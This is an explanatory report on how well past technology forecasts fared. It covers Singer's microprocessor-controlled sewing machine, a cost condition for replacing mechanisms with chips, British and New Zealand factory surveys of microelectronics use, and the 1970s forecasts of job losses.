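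*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright scored the forecasts. Eight experts independently graded each one on a five-point scale: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for one that had not happened yet, 4 for one that was wrong, and 5 for one that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as correct if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45% passed.

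About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication in Albright's study were correct. None of the other eight fields, which included materials, defence, health and aerospace, scored above about 50%. The four forecasts with the best grades were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple applications for lasers. The four worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

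The overall score depends heavily on the judge. The futurist Andy Hines judged that 49% of the same list had clearly happened and another 25% had come close, while Rantanen (2007) counted only about 20 of the 100. Albright's panellists also differed greatly in how many they accepted. The difference between fields is better evidence than the total, because the same eight people graded every field.

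It may still make the computer forecasts look better than they were. By 1967, companies had been using computers for payroll for more than a decade, so "pervasive business use of computers" was a fairly safe prediction. It was also broad enough to be right without identifying any job the computer would take over.

Kahn and Wiener were much too confident about the list as a whole. They also published 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If all 100 innovations on the main list were likelier than that, at least 83 of them should have happened. Muehlhauser considers this the best interpretation but points out that many items are ambiguous. He also notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same items, so it is hard to know how difficult they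 were.

Albright attributes the computing score to the long-running rise in capability and fall in cost of computers and communications, which anyone could see in 1967. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, had described part of this trend two years earlier. Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, which made integrated circuits, complete electronic circuits on a single chip. He observed that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had been doubling about every year. He extrapolated from 50 components in 1965 to 65,000 by 1975, a little over ten doublings. He also expected the manufacturing cost of each component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970.

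Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends of this kind, but it is hard to know which ones will last. The economist John Kay points out that someone in 1966 who extrapolated past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large area where extrapolation would have predicted too little.

### Electronic memory and the disk drive

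Forecasters have also expected electronics to replace existing technology much sooner than it did. Ralph Gomory, a former head of research at IBM, gave the example of the disk drive at a workshop reported in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). A disk drive stores data magnetically on a spinning disk and reads it with a small head that flies just above the surface. Many people expected electronic memory, which has no moving parts, to replace disk drives soon.

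In the mid-1980s, disk drive heads flew about a thousandth of a millimetre above the disk and often touched it, because the surface was seldom perfectly flat. Most people reasonably doubted that engineers could lower the heads any further to pack data more tightly. Engineers found a way, and Gomory judged that disk drives had since improved at least as fast as semiconductors.

The forecasters had extrapolated the progress of the new technology while assuming that the old one would stand still. A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose electronic memory costs R times as much as disk storage for the same amount of data. If its cost halves every n years and the cost of disk storage halves every d years, they will cost the same after

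log₂(R) ÷ (1/n − 1/d) years.

In an invented example, electronic memory starts at 100 times the cost of disk, and its cost halves every two years. If disk costs never change, memory becomes as cheap as disk after about 13 years. If disk costs halve every three years, this takes about 40 years, and if they also halve every two years, memory remains 100 times as expensive.

Flash memory, a type of chip that keeps its data when the power is off, replaced disk drives in most laptops during the 2010s. Large data centres kept using disks for bulk storage because disks cost less for the same amount of data.

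Gomory also described how IBM correctly predicted that hardware prices would fall but misjudged what would follow. The company concluded that its profits would depend on producing software more cheaply. It spent three years on Future Systems, a project meant to make programming easier, but never released it. The large gain in software productivity came instead when companies stopped commissioning their own programs and bought ready-made packages.

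### The computer as a component

Haigh and Ceruzzi point out that computers have replaced some older technologies outright, including slide rules, filing cabinets and typewriters. In other cases, they write, the computer has "dissolved the insides" of a product that still looks the same from the outside. Early forecasters may have foreseen only the computers that people would use directly, and missed those inside other products.

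Some forecasters did foresee computers replacing existing mechanisms. In 1949 Berkeley wrote about automatic control of gunfire, robot pilots for aircraft, guided missiles, and factories so automatic that one watchman could look after them. By the early 1960s computers were beginning to control steel mills, chemical plants and the manufacture of ice cream. In 1965 Moore predicted "automatic controls for automobiles" and wrote that an electronic wristwatch needed only a display to be feasible. Moore therefore foresaw electronics replacing at least one mechanism that already worked well in an ordinary product.

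Most of the other examples were large, expensive or military. Berkeley wanted an international agency to inspect factories that could make guided missiles, robot pilots and gunfire controls. He assumed these factories would be easy to identify because the work took so much skill. That assumption would not hold for a cheap programmable chip that any toy maker could buy.

Moore thought integrated circuits had the most potential in "the production of large systems", such as telephone networks and more powerful computers. He also expected electronics to perform many functions that other techniques performed "inadequately" or not at all. Neither description covers small mechanisms that already worked adequately, such as the pins and comb of a musical box.

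Kahn and Wiener's list shows why forecasters can easily leave out this kind of substitution. One of their successful forecasts, "simple inexpensive home video recording and playing", describes what the customer gets. Albright's judges could mark it correct without asking whether a computer or a set of mechanical switches controlled the recorder. A forecaster could therefore predict products correctly without knowing which ones would contain a computer.

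The record supports the narrower claim that forecasters expected computers to control costly systems but paid little attention to cheap products whose mechanisms already worked. Even this claim rests largely on what a few well-known authors did not mention. A watchmaker or an appliance engineer may have considered putting computers in such products without publishing the idea.

Moore was predicting the spread of circuits, and the circuit in a watch need not be a programmable computer. He recognised that design costs could be an obstacle. If a circuit costs $100,000 to design, that adds $100 to the cost of each chip when a manufacturer sells 1,000 of them, but only ten cents when it sells a million. Moore suggested spreading the cost over identical circuits or finding more flexible design methods. He did not suggest selling a small programmable computer on one chip for thousands of different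 jobs. Intel, which he co-founded in 1968, began doing that with the microprocessor in 1971.

A reader of Moore's article could have roughly estimated when computers would be cheap enough to use as parts. If the $30,000 price of an LGP-30 had fallen tenfold every five years from 1965, it would have reached $30 in 1980. Moore, however, predicted a tenfold fall only until 1970, and only in the cost of components. To predict which products would change first, the reader would also have needed to know what manufacturers were paying for the gears, cams and switches that a $30 computer could replace.

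## Microprocessors in sewing machines and seven other products

A *microprocessor* is a programmable computer processor on a single chip. In April 1969, according to Intel's *Announcing a New Era of Integrated Electronics*, the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel to make twelve chips for a desktop calculator. Each chip's physical layout would have fixed its function. The Intel engineer Ted Hoff thought this design too cumbersome, and Intel proposed four chips instead. One of them, later known as the 4004, became the first microprocessor Intel sold. It followed a program stored in memory, so its function could be changed by changing the program.

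Busicom owned the exclusive rights to the 4004, but the desktop calculator market collapsed during development and the company wanted a lower price. In May 1971, at the urging of the chip's designers, Intel returned Busicom's $60,000 investment in exchange for the right to sell the 4004 for anything except calculators. Texas Instruments introduced a rival chip around the same time, and according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Happy 50th birthday 4004 and thank you*, nobody may ever know which company had a working microprocessor first.

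### One chip for many jobs

A microprocessor reads instructions from memory and carries them out in order. It takes in numbers from switches and sensors and puts out numbers that can turn on a lamp, open a valve or move a motor. A cam or a set of gears can also turn an input into a movement, but its shape fixes the relation between the two. With a microprocessor, the maker sets that relation by writing a program. The same mass-produced chip can therefore replace many unrelated mechanisms, which solves the design-cost problem Moore raised in 1965.

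An *embedded system* is a computer built into another product to control it, and most users never notice it. Goldblum (1979), in *Management Services and the Microprocessor*, compared the microprocessor to the electric motor. Most people never bought a motor on its own, but a modern kitchen of the time often contained ten or more.

*MOS/LSI launches the low-cost processor* (Lapidus, 1972) includes a list by Intel's engineers of 40 typical applications for microprocessors, among them machine tools, traffic control, radar, parking garage fees and a music synthesizer. The list had no household appliances, and the entry closest to sewing was a colour analyser for the textile industry. Most of the uses were in equipment that already contained electronics.

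Three years later the prospects looked broader. *The Microcomputer* (Kleiman, 1975), a study for the US Department of Defense, drew on interviews with managers at all the major microprocessor manufacturers. Kleiman expected electronics to take over many mechanical functions in consumer, industrial and government equipment, including home appliances, which had resisted the change until then. But Kleiman thought few makers or users had considered how large the effect might be. By then Singer, an American company over a century old, had already put a chip in a sewing machine.

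### Singer's Athena 2000

To sew a zigzag, a machine has to move the needle sideways between stitches. For more elaborate patterns, it also has to change how far and in which direction the cloth moves. Older machines did this with cams, which are discs with shaped edges. A lever rested against the edge, and as the disc turned, its bumps and hollows moved the lever, which shifted the needle or the cloth. The shape of the cam therefore determined the stitch.

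Singer began developing an electronic sewing machine in about 1971, partly because the spread of synthetic textiles was making mechanical machines more complex. Each kind of textile needed different treatment (a stretchy knit, for example, needs a stitch that stretches with it), and manufacturers had responded by adding more cams and gears. Singer was also losing ground to Japanese firms and to American chain stores that sold Japanese machines. The main source is *Microprocessor Applications and Industrial Development* (Lund, 1982), a paper for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization.

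One of Singer's patents, *Sewing machine stitch pattern generation using servo controls*, describes how electronics could replace the cams. Each turn of the machine's main shaft produces one electrical pulse. A counter adds up the pulses, and its total selects the next stitch from a memory chip. The chip supplies two five-digit binary numbers, one for the needle and one for the cloth, and each can specify 32 positions. A converter turns each number into a voltage, which drives a lightweight coil of wire between two magnets. The coil pushes a lever, a sensor measures the lever's position, and an amplifier corrects any difference from the intended position. At 600 stitches a minute, all this has to happen in less than a tenth of a second.

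The Athena 2000, which went on sale in 1975, offered 25 stitch patterns at the touch of a button, including outlines of a dog and a tulip. Lund writes that a pattern required at most about 30 needle and cloth positions. The patent used ten binary digits per position, so all 25 patterns needed at most about 7,500 digits. Four of the 2,048-digit memory chips that Intel was selling in 1972 could have held them.

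According to Lund, the new design eliminated "hundreds of conventional parts". The electronics replaced the parts that stored and selected the patterns. Most of the basic mechanism stayed, at least in the version the patent describes. The main shaft still drove the needle up and down, and a toothed bar still pulled the cloth along. One cam remained to drive that bar.

Inventors had patented electronically controlled sewing machines before there were microprocessors. *Sewing machine stitch pattern generation from stitch data stored in static memory* (Wurst, 1974), another Singer patent, cites American examples from 1961 and 1963. The difficulty was turning stored numbers into movement. Earlier systems used electromagnets or stepping motors, whose moving parts were too heavy to be accurate at high sewing speeds, and they could not correct errors. Singer had to develop special motors for the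 needle and the cloth, so a forecaster who followed only the price of chips would have missed the mechanical part of the problem.

Shakil (1981), an article on the project in *Microprocessors*, states in its subtitle that the machine "surprised the skeptics". There were good reasons to be sceptical in 1971. Kleiman reports that the 4004 first cost $300 to $400 in small quantities, excluding memory and motors. The Science Museum Group's *Singer Futura sewing machine, with accessories and original packaging* records that the Futura, a complete electronic sewing machine, went on sale in Britain in October 1976 for £375. Anyone who judged the idea by the first chip's price would have rejected it.

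Singer had a chip designed for the Athena instead of using the 4004. Lund says the technology of 1971 to 1975 made this necessary, whereas a team starting in 1979 would have bought a standard chip and programmed it. Sources disagree about whether the Athena contained a computer. Lund and Shakil describe it as controlled by a microprocessor, but Singer calls it the first electronic machine and reserves "computer-controlled" for a 1978 model. Because a chip that can only run a sewing machine is itself a dedicated mechanism, the Athena is clear evidence that electronics could replace cams, but weaker evidence that a general-purpose component could do so by 1975.

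The project took about 25 people four years and cost about $10 million, including tooling. Singer's factories changed from making and fitting metal parts to buying and assembling components, which required fewer workers and less skill. The company could now introduce a new model by changing the program and the artwork on the control panel, as it did when it replaced the dog stitch with a locomotive. But the remaining mechanical parts had to be more precise, repairers in Singer's shops needed training, and relying on a custom chip made the company more vulnerable to supply interruptions.

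Lund credits Singer with a five-year technical lead, which helped it maintain its income from sewing machines in a shrinking market. According to Time's *Dropped Stitch*, sales began to fall in the mid-1970s from a peak of 3 million machines a year, because of Asian competition and because customers no longer had time to sew.

### The study of eight products

Lund knew the Athena from a study that the British Department of Industry had commissioned from the Center for Policy Alternatives at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to help British manufacturers learn from American experience. In 1978 and 1979 Lund, M. A. Sirbu and J. M. Utterback prepared detailed case studies of eight applications: sewing machines, cars, word processors, postage scales, medical equipment, crane monitors, factory process control, and the heating and cooling controls of large buildings. They asked why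 firms had adopted microprocessors, what it took to develop a successful product, and how the change affected producers, users, skills and employment. By the end of June 1980 the department had distributed 1,032 copies of the report, all to British organisations, according to the record of the British Parliament (Hansard, 1980). In Bresnahan's terms, the government was trying to spread entrepreneurial knowledge, which firms seldom have about one another's business.

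All eight projects needed only a modest design effort. The successful teams had two key people: one who understood both what the product had to do and the engineering disciplines needed to design it, and one whom Lund calls a "creative programmer". They needed few other specialists, particularly when the firm already made and sold an earlier version of the product.

People often complained that suitable sensors and actuators did not exist for many possible uses of microprocessors. An *actuator* is a device that turns a signal into movement, such as Singer's moving coil. Lund says this had held back many attractive applications. Microprocessors could also be sensitive to heat, radio interference and static electricity. New cash registers in shops sometimes lost the data in their memory when a customer who had walked across a carpet touched them.

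The amount of redesign varied widely. *Microelectronics and Latin American development* (Lahera and Nochteff, 1983) distinguishes products that microelectronics improved, such as the car, from products it transformed in composition, cost and performance, such as the computer, and from new products, such as the word processor. The sewing machine falls between the first two groups, because its insides changed far more than the way people used it. The heating controls kept their purpose but had an entirely new layout.

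Lahera and Nochteff also describe how replacement affects a product's manufacturer and suppliers. To the manufacturer, an integrated circuit is a "black box" that replaces dozens or sometimes hundreds of parts. The number of specialised suppliers then falls sharply, and the manufacturer becomes less able to break a technology into pieces it can understand or make itself. Wages also fell from 40% to 20% of manufacturing costs when electronics replaced electromechanical parts in telephone exchanges.

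The researchers chose attractive applications that firms had already developed, so the study shows how substitution worked where it succeeded, but not how many manufacturers considered a microprocessor and rejected it, or how many never thought of it.

### Heating controls

In large buildings of the 1970s, separate thermostats, humidity controls and timers usually ran the fans, heaters, chillers and pumps. A mechanic had to walk to each device to change its setting by hand. Repeated trips were expensive, so building managers tended to choose settings for average conditions and leave them alone. This worked well enough until energy prices rose steeply.

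Large firms such as Honeywell and IBM were the first to offer computer control. Their systems used one large central computer, which also ran the clocks, lighting, security and fire detection. The systems were expensive, inflexible and hard to maintain, and the central computer was unreliable. Cheaper, more reliable minicomputers followed, but a failure of the central machine still left the whole building without control.

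Two MIT students started Computer Controls Corporation, which put a small computer beside each machine or group of machines and linked these computers to a central one that staff used for monitoring and reprogramming. If a local computer failed, only the machines near it were affected, and the local computers could keep running their existing programs if the central one failed. A single loop of six-wire telephone-type cable replaced the extensive wiring of the older systems.

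Suppose a building has 20 groups of machines and each computer is down 1% of the time. With one central computer, the whole building is without control 1% of the time. With 20 local computers that fail independently, the average share of machines without control is still 1%, but failures are more frequent and less serious. At least one group is without control about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰), while the chance that all 20 fail together is negligible.

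Computer Controls could also connect to a customer's system by telephone to find faults or install better software, so it could change how a building's heating worked without anyone visiting.

The first version took less than three years to develop. Outside workshops made the circuits, suppliers sold the company standard chips, and electrical contractors installed the systems. The early product could only switch equipment between two positions, which was a serious weakness. The company spent two years rewriting the software so that each local computer could adjust its machines continuously. By 1982 it had 25 employees and had installed about 350 microcomputers. The American market was worth about $1 billion a year when the MIT team studied it.

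The small computers replaced two kinds of existing complexity: the mechanic's rounds and the central computer with its wiring. Customers gained mainly through lower energy use, and the energy bill was their main reason to change heating controls. Factory owners who bought electric motors, by contrast, had found coal savings a minor benefit.

### When replacement pays

A simple condition brings these costs together. Let P be the cost of the processor, A the cost of the sensors and actuators it needs, D the cost of designing the new version and N the number of units sold. Let M be the cost of the old mechanism and V the value of any added functions, per unit. Replacement pays when

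P + A + D/N < M + V.

Suppose a mechanism costs $40, and its electronic replacement needs $20 of actuators and adds no new functions. Designing the replacement costs $500,000, which adds $5 to each of the 100,000 units the manufacturer expects to sell.

| Processor cost | Total cost of electronic version | Compared with the $40 mechanism |
|---:|---:|---|
| $60 | $85 | $45 more |
| $15 | $40 | breaks even |
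| $5 | $30 | $10 less |

These prices are realistic for the period. Lapidus gives a bulk price of $60 for Intel's second, more powerful processor in 1972. According to Goldblum, a popular chip of similar type cost about $10 by 1979, and some older, simpler chips cost less than $1.

The condition implies that processors will first replace costly mechanisms in products with large sales. Even with a $5 processor, the manufacturer in the example has to sell more than 33,333 units to save money. If it sells only 20,000, design adds $25 to the cost of each unit, and the electronic version costs $10 more than the mechanism. Singer's $10 million would have added $100 to the cost of each machine if it sold 100,000, but only $10 if it sold a million.

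The condition also explains why makers of minicomputers were right to be calm about microprocessors in 1972. Roger Cady of the Digital Equipment Corporation told Lapidus that the processor was a small part of a computer system's cost. Memory, software, attached equipment and customer support cost much more, so a cheaper processor would barely change the total. In a product with a costly mechanism and inexpensive actuators, the processor's price could determine whether replacing the mechanism saved money.

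Forecasters can easily underestimate P if they count only the processor, because the relevant cost is that of a working controller. Electronic Design (1974), a trade magazine, warned engineers that a processor might need many more chips to connect it to memory and other equipment. Lapidus likewise put the cost of a practical computer at several hundred dollars when the processor alone cost about $50. If a $10 processor in the example needs another $10 of supporting circuits, the total rises to $45 and replacement doesn't save money.

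Small errors about the old product matter just as much. Between Lapidus's price of $60 in late 1972 and Goldblum's of $10 in 1979, the price of a processor halved about every two years and eight months. At that rate, it would have reached the $15 break-even point in 1978. If the actuators cost $30 instead of $20, the break-even price falls to $5, which the processor would not have reached until 1982. A $10 error in the cost of the actuators therefore shifts the forecast by four years, even if the forecaster is exactly right about chip prices.

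The value of added functions can have the opposite effect. If customers would pay $20 more for a wider choice of stitches, the break-even price of the processor rises from $15 to $35. Singer and Computer Controls both depended on this value, which is the hardest term for an outsider to estimate. A chip designer could have seen its importance only by knowing that knitted fabrics were spreading, or that mechanics left thermostats at average settings.

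The condition also leaves out the possibility that makers may improve the old mechanism, as the makers of disk drives did. It doesn't include the risk of relying on a single chip supplier, the cost of retraining repairers, or the value of useful features of the old mechanism that never had a price, such as letting a repairer see which part had broken.

Money already spent also changes the result. Suppose that $15 of the mechanism's $40 cost pays for tools that the manufacturer already owns and cannot sell. Making one more mechanism then costs only $25, the same as the electronic version's actuators and design, so switching would save nothing even if the processor were free. A new competitor without those tools would still compare the electronic version with the full $40. Owners of line-shaft factories had been in the same position as the established manufacturer, since replacing a serviceable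 plant rarely paid.

### Why specialists might not do the sum

As with the musical box, the people who know M seldom follow P. An expert in cams who checks whether to replace them with a processor when one costs $60 will find that the answer is clearly no, and nothing in the daily work of cutting cams prompts a second check.

Even people who know about a better component may be slow to use it. Goldblum gives three reasons why the electronics industry did not immediately replace vacuum tubes with transistors, which were better in almost every way. Tube makers could not use their production lines to make transistors. Engineers had to redesign many circuits for transistors, and preferred the tubes they knew. And manufacturers hesitated to sell products that would make their existing ones obsolete. All three reasons could apply to a maker of mechanical sewing machines.

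Singer therefore doesn't fit well with the idea that specialists in an old mechanism are the last to see its replacement. Its cam-based machines were selling in large numbers when it began work on an electronic one, around the time Intel introduced the 4004. Intel's engineers later drew up a list of microprocessor uses that included no household appliances. Lund found Singer's early start surprising in such an old and dominant firm. Singer had a strong incentive, because new fabrics and Japanese competitors were already threatening its existing machines. Its team also combined knowledge of sewing and electronics, and included someone who understood both. After the electronic machine succeeded, Singer set up a corporate Office of Innovation to look for other new products, but the office had disappeared by 1982.

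## Surveys of microelectronics in British and New Zealand factories, 1981 to 1987

The MIT researchers had studied only firms that used microprocessors successfully. To measure how far the technology had spread, the Policy Studies Institute (PSI), an independent research body in London, surveyed British factories in 1981, 1983 and 1985. In 1986 the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research asked factories there largely the same questions. Vickery and Northcott write that few countries had comprehensive figures on the spread of these technologies until the early 1980s.

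### What the surveys counted

The first British survey covered 1,200 factories with more than 20 employees. Parliamentary figures in Hansard show that 30.3% used microelectronics or intended to, 7.8% in their products and 26.6% in production. By 1983 the total had risen to 47%, according to Hansard (1984). Both totals include factories that only planned to use microelectronics, although a minister quoted in Hansard (1986) said it "was used" in 47% of factories.

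*The Diffusion of Microelectronics through New Zealand Manufacturing* (Bowie and Bollard, 1987) reports the New Zealand results. In October and November 1986, interviewers telephoned the person at each site most likely to know about microelectronics. They completed 387 interviews, and 65 people refused. The survey defined microelectronics as microprocessors or custom chips that did the same job, which excluded simpler electronics.

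A *product application* is a chip in a product the factory sells, and a *process application* is a chip in the equipment the factory uses to make its products. The same chip can count as both, as the chip in an electronic sewing machine is a product application for the machine's maker and a process application for the clothing factory that buys the machine. In New Zealand, 12% of the sites had product applications in production and 54% had process applications.

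Bowie and Bollard acknowledge that these counts are crude. A toaster with a chip in place of its old control counts as a product application, and so does a microwave oven, which is a new product. The totals therefore don't show how much of the growth was substitution. They also don't show how heavily a factory relied on the technology. Only 13% of the New Zealand sites reported that microelectronics controlled more than half of their production processes.

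### Size and industry

Use in production rose steeply with the size of the site.

| Employees at the New Zealand site | Used in processes | Used in products |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1–19 | 17% | 5% |
| 20–49 | 40% | 7% |
| 50–99 | 64% | 16% |
| 100–199 | 61% | 15% |
| 200 or more | 86% | 16% |

The researchers aimed for the same number of interviews in each size band, although small factories far outnumber large ones. The 54% is therefore close to a plain average of the five bands' rates of use, and the share of process users among all New Zealand factories must have been lower. If a country had the same rates in each band, but 70% of its factories were in the smallest band and 15%, 8%, 4% and 3% were in the others, only 28% of its factories would be process users.

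The British figures for 1983 differ between sources. Bowie and Bollard report that 13% of the factories in the sample used microelectronics in their products and 55% in their processes. *The Micro-Electronic Revolution and its Impact on Labour and Employment* (Fischer, 1989) gives 10% and 43%. These lower figures are probably adjusted to match the real mix of factories. Bowie and Bollard concluded that New Zealand in 1986 had roughly reached Britain's 1983 level. But the factories in the British sample were about four times as large on average as the New Zealand ones, so New Zealand may have been less than three years behind.

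Larger factories had more money and more technical staff, but part of their lead came from having more machines, since one machine with a chip was enough to make a factory a user. If a quarter of all machines contain a chip, a workshop with one machine has a 25% chance of being a user, a factory with five has a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵), and a factory with ten has a 94% chance. Large factories would therefore look more advanced even if their managers were no better informed.

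The British figures for 1983, from Fischer, also show a wide spread by industry.

| British industry, 1983 | Used in products | Used in processes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Electrical and electronics | 50% | 51% |
| Metalworking and engineering | 28% | 45% |
| Transport equipment | 14% | 33% |
| Printing | 0% | 62% |
| Chemicals | 0% | 51% |
| Food | 0% | 60% |

New Zealand had a similar pattern. Of its 47 product users, 21 made metal goods, machinery and equipment. Process users were in every industry, with many in food, textiles and paper.

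### The answer "no scope"

In New Zealand, 90 of the 387 sites (23%) saw no scope for microelectronics in either their products or their processes. These sites made up more than two-thirds of those that neither used microelectronics nor planned to. In Britain, the share that saw no scope fell from 42% in 1981 to 34% in 1983.

| British factories | 1981 | 1983 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Using or planning to use microelectronics | 30% | 47% |
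| Saw no scope for it | 42% | 34% |
| Remainder, mostly factories that saw scope but had no plans | 28% | 19% |

A forecaster in 1981 who took "no scope" literally would have concluded that microelectronics could never reach more than 58% of factories. The same method would have given a limit of 66% in 1983.

The New Zealand survey was a single round of interviews, and the British figures given to Parliament are national totals for different years, so neither shows what later happened at a particular factory that had answered "no scope". The British fall of eight points is probably not chance, since with about 1,200 factories in each survey, sampling alone would seldom produce a difference of more than about four points. Closures could explain some of the fall, but to explain all of it, 12 of every 42 factories that saw no scope would have had to close within two years while every other factory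 survived. It is more likely that many managers came to see a use they had missed.

By 1985 the factories in the British sample were using microelectronics in well over 150 kinds of product, about twice as many as in 1983 and six times as many as in 1981. They had therefore added at least 125 kinds in four years. The count depends on how finely the surveyors divided products into kinds. It also doesn't show what the makers had expected in 1981, when some may have seen no use for microelectronics in their products and others may already have had a design under way.

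Some managers saw no scope for microelectronics in their processes because, they said, their company was too small, they made goods in short runs or in too many varieties, or skilled workers made the products by hand. Bowie and Bollard thought that many of these firms were unaware of what was possible. They have a good case for two of the common reasons, short runs and variety, which could favour microelectronics. Fischer writes that computer-controlled machine tools worked best for repeated small and medium-sized batches, because a new program could replace much of the work of setting up the machine.

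Other "no scope" answers may have been sensible, since a very small workshop might never recover the price of a computer-controlled lathe. Bowie and Bollard also criticise firms that waited for old equipment to wear out, suggesting that these firms struggled to accept that a working machine could be obsolete. That seems too harsh, because replacing working equipment often doesn't pay, as the owners of line-shaft factories had found. In Hansard (1982), a British minister defending a government scheme to promote microelectronics similarly complained that too many companies had "not yet recognised the tremendous scope" of the technology.

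Of the 36 New Zealand non-users who saw a possible use for microelectronics in their processes, 14 did not know whether their main Australian rivals had already adopted it.

### Something to measure, monitor or control

Bowie and Bollard write that microelectronics suits, in principle, almost any product in which there is "something to measure, monitor or control". Fischer gives the same rule.

The rule is a good guide to what is possible. A forecaster using it would have considered fire extinguishers, motor mowers and water pumps, which New Zealand factories were making with microelectronics by 1986. It also explains why food makers used chips in their processes but not their products. A chip can control an oven's temperature and timer, but there is nothing for it to control in a baked loaf.

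Eight of the New Zealand product users were in textiles, clothing and leather, where Bowie and Bollard had not expected any. They suggested that some of these firms might make leather cases for electronic equipment, sports clothing that measured speed or distance, or unrelated products as a sideline.

The rule, however, excludes too little to be a good forecasting tool. The stitch of a sewing machine, the temperature of a building and the notes of a musical box all needed control long before anyone made a microprocessor. A forecaster could not use the rule to tell which of them would change first, or when. Bowie and Bollard add that in practice the gain has to outweigh the extra cost and complexity, which is close to the condition under which replacement is worthwhile.

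The spread by industry also gives the rule only limited support, because two things could explain why electrical and engineering firms were ahead. Their products had plenty to control, and they employed people who understood chips. In New Zealand, firms that used microelectronics in their products were heavily concentrated in those industries and had an average of 7.3 engineers with microelectronics expertise, compared with 2.9 at firms that used it in their processes. Food factories help to separate the two explanations. They had much to control and no obvious reason to employ chip designers, yet 60% of those in Britain were using microelectronics in their processes by 1983.

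### Chips inside bought machines

Most factories did not design the electronics in their processes. In New Zealand, 76% of factories that used microelectronics in their processes, or had firm plans to, bought at least some of it as a standard item from a supplier's catalogue, and only 9% designed and made any themselves. For factories that used it in their products, the figures were 45% and 20%. The supplier of a bought machine had already done the development work and employed the people who understood the chip. The buyer only needed to know whether the new oven, loom or weighing machine did its job well enough to justify the price.

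This explains how the technology could reach factories with no electronics staff. About 42% of New Zealand's process users had no engineer with microelectronics expertise. Their uses included grading fish fillets, drying timber and bottling beer. Several clothing factories listed automatic sewing machines, so the same kind of substitution Singer had made, of electronics for cams, had reached industrial sewing rooms. The factory owners did not need to know how to make that substitution themselves.

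Buying a machine was also quicker than redesigning a product. The PSI's 1981 survey found that factories typically took about a year to get a first process application into production, and about two years for a product application. Even with suppliers' help, the technical problem that New Zealand's process users mentioned most often was a lack of people with microelectronics expertise, at 21%.

Some New Zealand managers said they expected all their new production equipment to contain microelectronics. Once that happens, a factory adopts the technology whenever it replaces a worn-out machine, even if nobody there has considered chips. If machines last 20 years and owners replace them at a steady rate, half of all machines will contain a chip ten years after suppliers switch. Asking a few machine makers about their next models would therefore have been more useful for forecasting the use of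 microelectronics in production than asking hundreds of factory managers about the scope for it.

The survey results are also less certain where factories adopted microelectronics by buying equipment, because a manager may not know that a machine contains a chip, especially if it looks and works like the one it replaced. Some sites that reported no use may therefore have been using microelectronics, and business surveys of AI use have the same problem.

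### The job-loss forecasts

In the late 1970s, public debate about the microprocessor focused mostly on unemployment. Clive Jenkins and Barry Sherman predicted in *The Collapse of Work* (1979) that five million people in Britain would be unemployed by 1990. According to a study for the Government of Canada (1979), the same rate would leave 2.5 million Canadians unemployed. The Marxist writer Chris Harman quotes a confidential report to the British government by Ray Curnow and Iann Barron, who expected unemployment of 10 to 15% of the workforce. Harman also writes that the German electronics company Siemens thought up to 40% of German clerical staff, more than two million people, could be redundant by 1985.

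The Conservative Political Centre's *Cashing in on the Chips* (1979) disagreed, arguing that automation had always created more jobs than it destroyed and that the real difficulty was moving people between jobs. The British government declined to make a forecast. In Hansard (1978), a minister said that nobody could give detailed figures for job losses and gains, or predict accurately which industries would be most affected.

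For New Zealand, Duncan (1979), in *Work and the Microprocessor*, set out the method behind the numbers. Duncan took five industries, including manufacturing, transport and insurance, which employed 37% of the workforce. The paper then assumed that microprocessors would displace between half and three-quarters of their workers by 2001, rising in a straight line from zero in 1976. The number displaced in any year is

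total workforce × 0.37 × share displaced by that year.

For 1986 the low case is 1.485 million × 0.37 × 20%, or about 110,000 people, and the high case is 1.566 million × 0.37 × 30%, or about 174,000. By 2001 the range is 337,000 to 595,000. These estimates depend heavily on the share displaced, which is an assumption. Duncan supported it with examples such as German clockmaking, where employment fell from 32,000 in 1970 to 18,000 in 1978.

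Duncan also tested the result against productivity. In the low case, the remaining workers could maintain the industries' current output with almost no rise in output per worker over 25 years. Duncan rightly thought this absurd and concluded that the high case was more realistic. But productivity also rises for reasons unrelated to microprocessors, so the test tends to count all labour saving as an effect of the chip.

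### What happened to jobs in the factories

The New Zealand interviewers asked users how microelectronics had changed the number of jobs at their site over the previous two years. Of the 256 sites that used it or planned to, 68% reported no net change, 13% a rise and 15% a fall. The rest did not know or did not answer.

Counting sites could hide a few very large losses. Bowie and Bollard also list the job changes in bands, such as one to four or 20 to 29. Taking the middle of each band, and counting "50 or more" as 50, gives gains of about 460 jobs and losses of about 550. Four sites lost 50 or more jobs and three gained 50 or more, so the true totals could be considerably higher, but there is no sign of a collapse in employment.

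Bowie and Bollard concluded that the predicted "massive job losses" had not happened. This is a fair criticism of the forecasts of mass unemployment, but less fair to Duncan, who counted people who would need "redeployment", including those whose employer found them other work. A factory that moved a fifth of its staff from old tasks to new ones would have fitted Duncan's forecast, yet its manager could truthfully have told the interviewer that the number of jobs had not changed.

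British factories did worse. Fischer reports PSI estimates, scaled up to the whole country, that microelectronics eliminated 54,000 jobs and created 20,000 between 1981 and 1983. The net loss of 34,000 was about 5% of the total fall in manufacturing employment. From 1983 to 1985 the net loss rose to 87,000, which Fischer links mainly to more sophisticated computer-controlled production. The net loss over the four years was 121,000 jobs, far fewer than five million.

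Unemployment is a misleading test of these forecasts. It exceeded 10% in Britain for much of the 1980s, within the range that Curnow and Barron had given, but the PSI's estimates suggest that microelectronics in factories accounted for only a small part of that unemployment.

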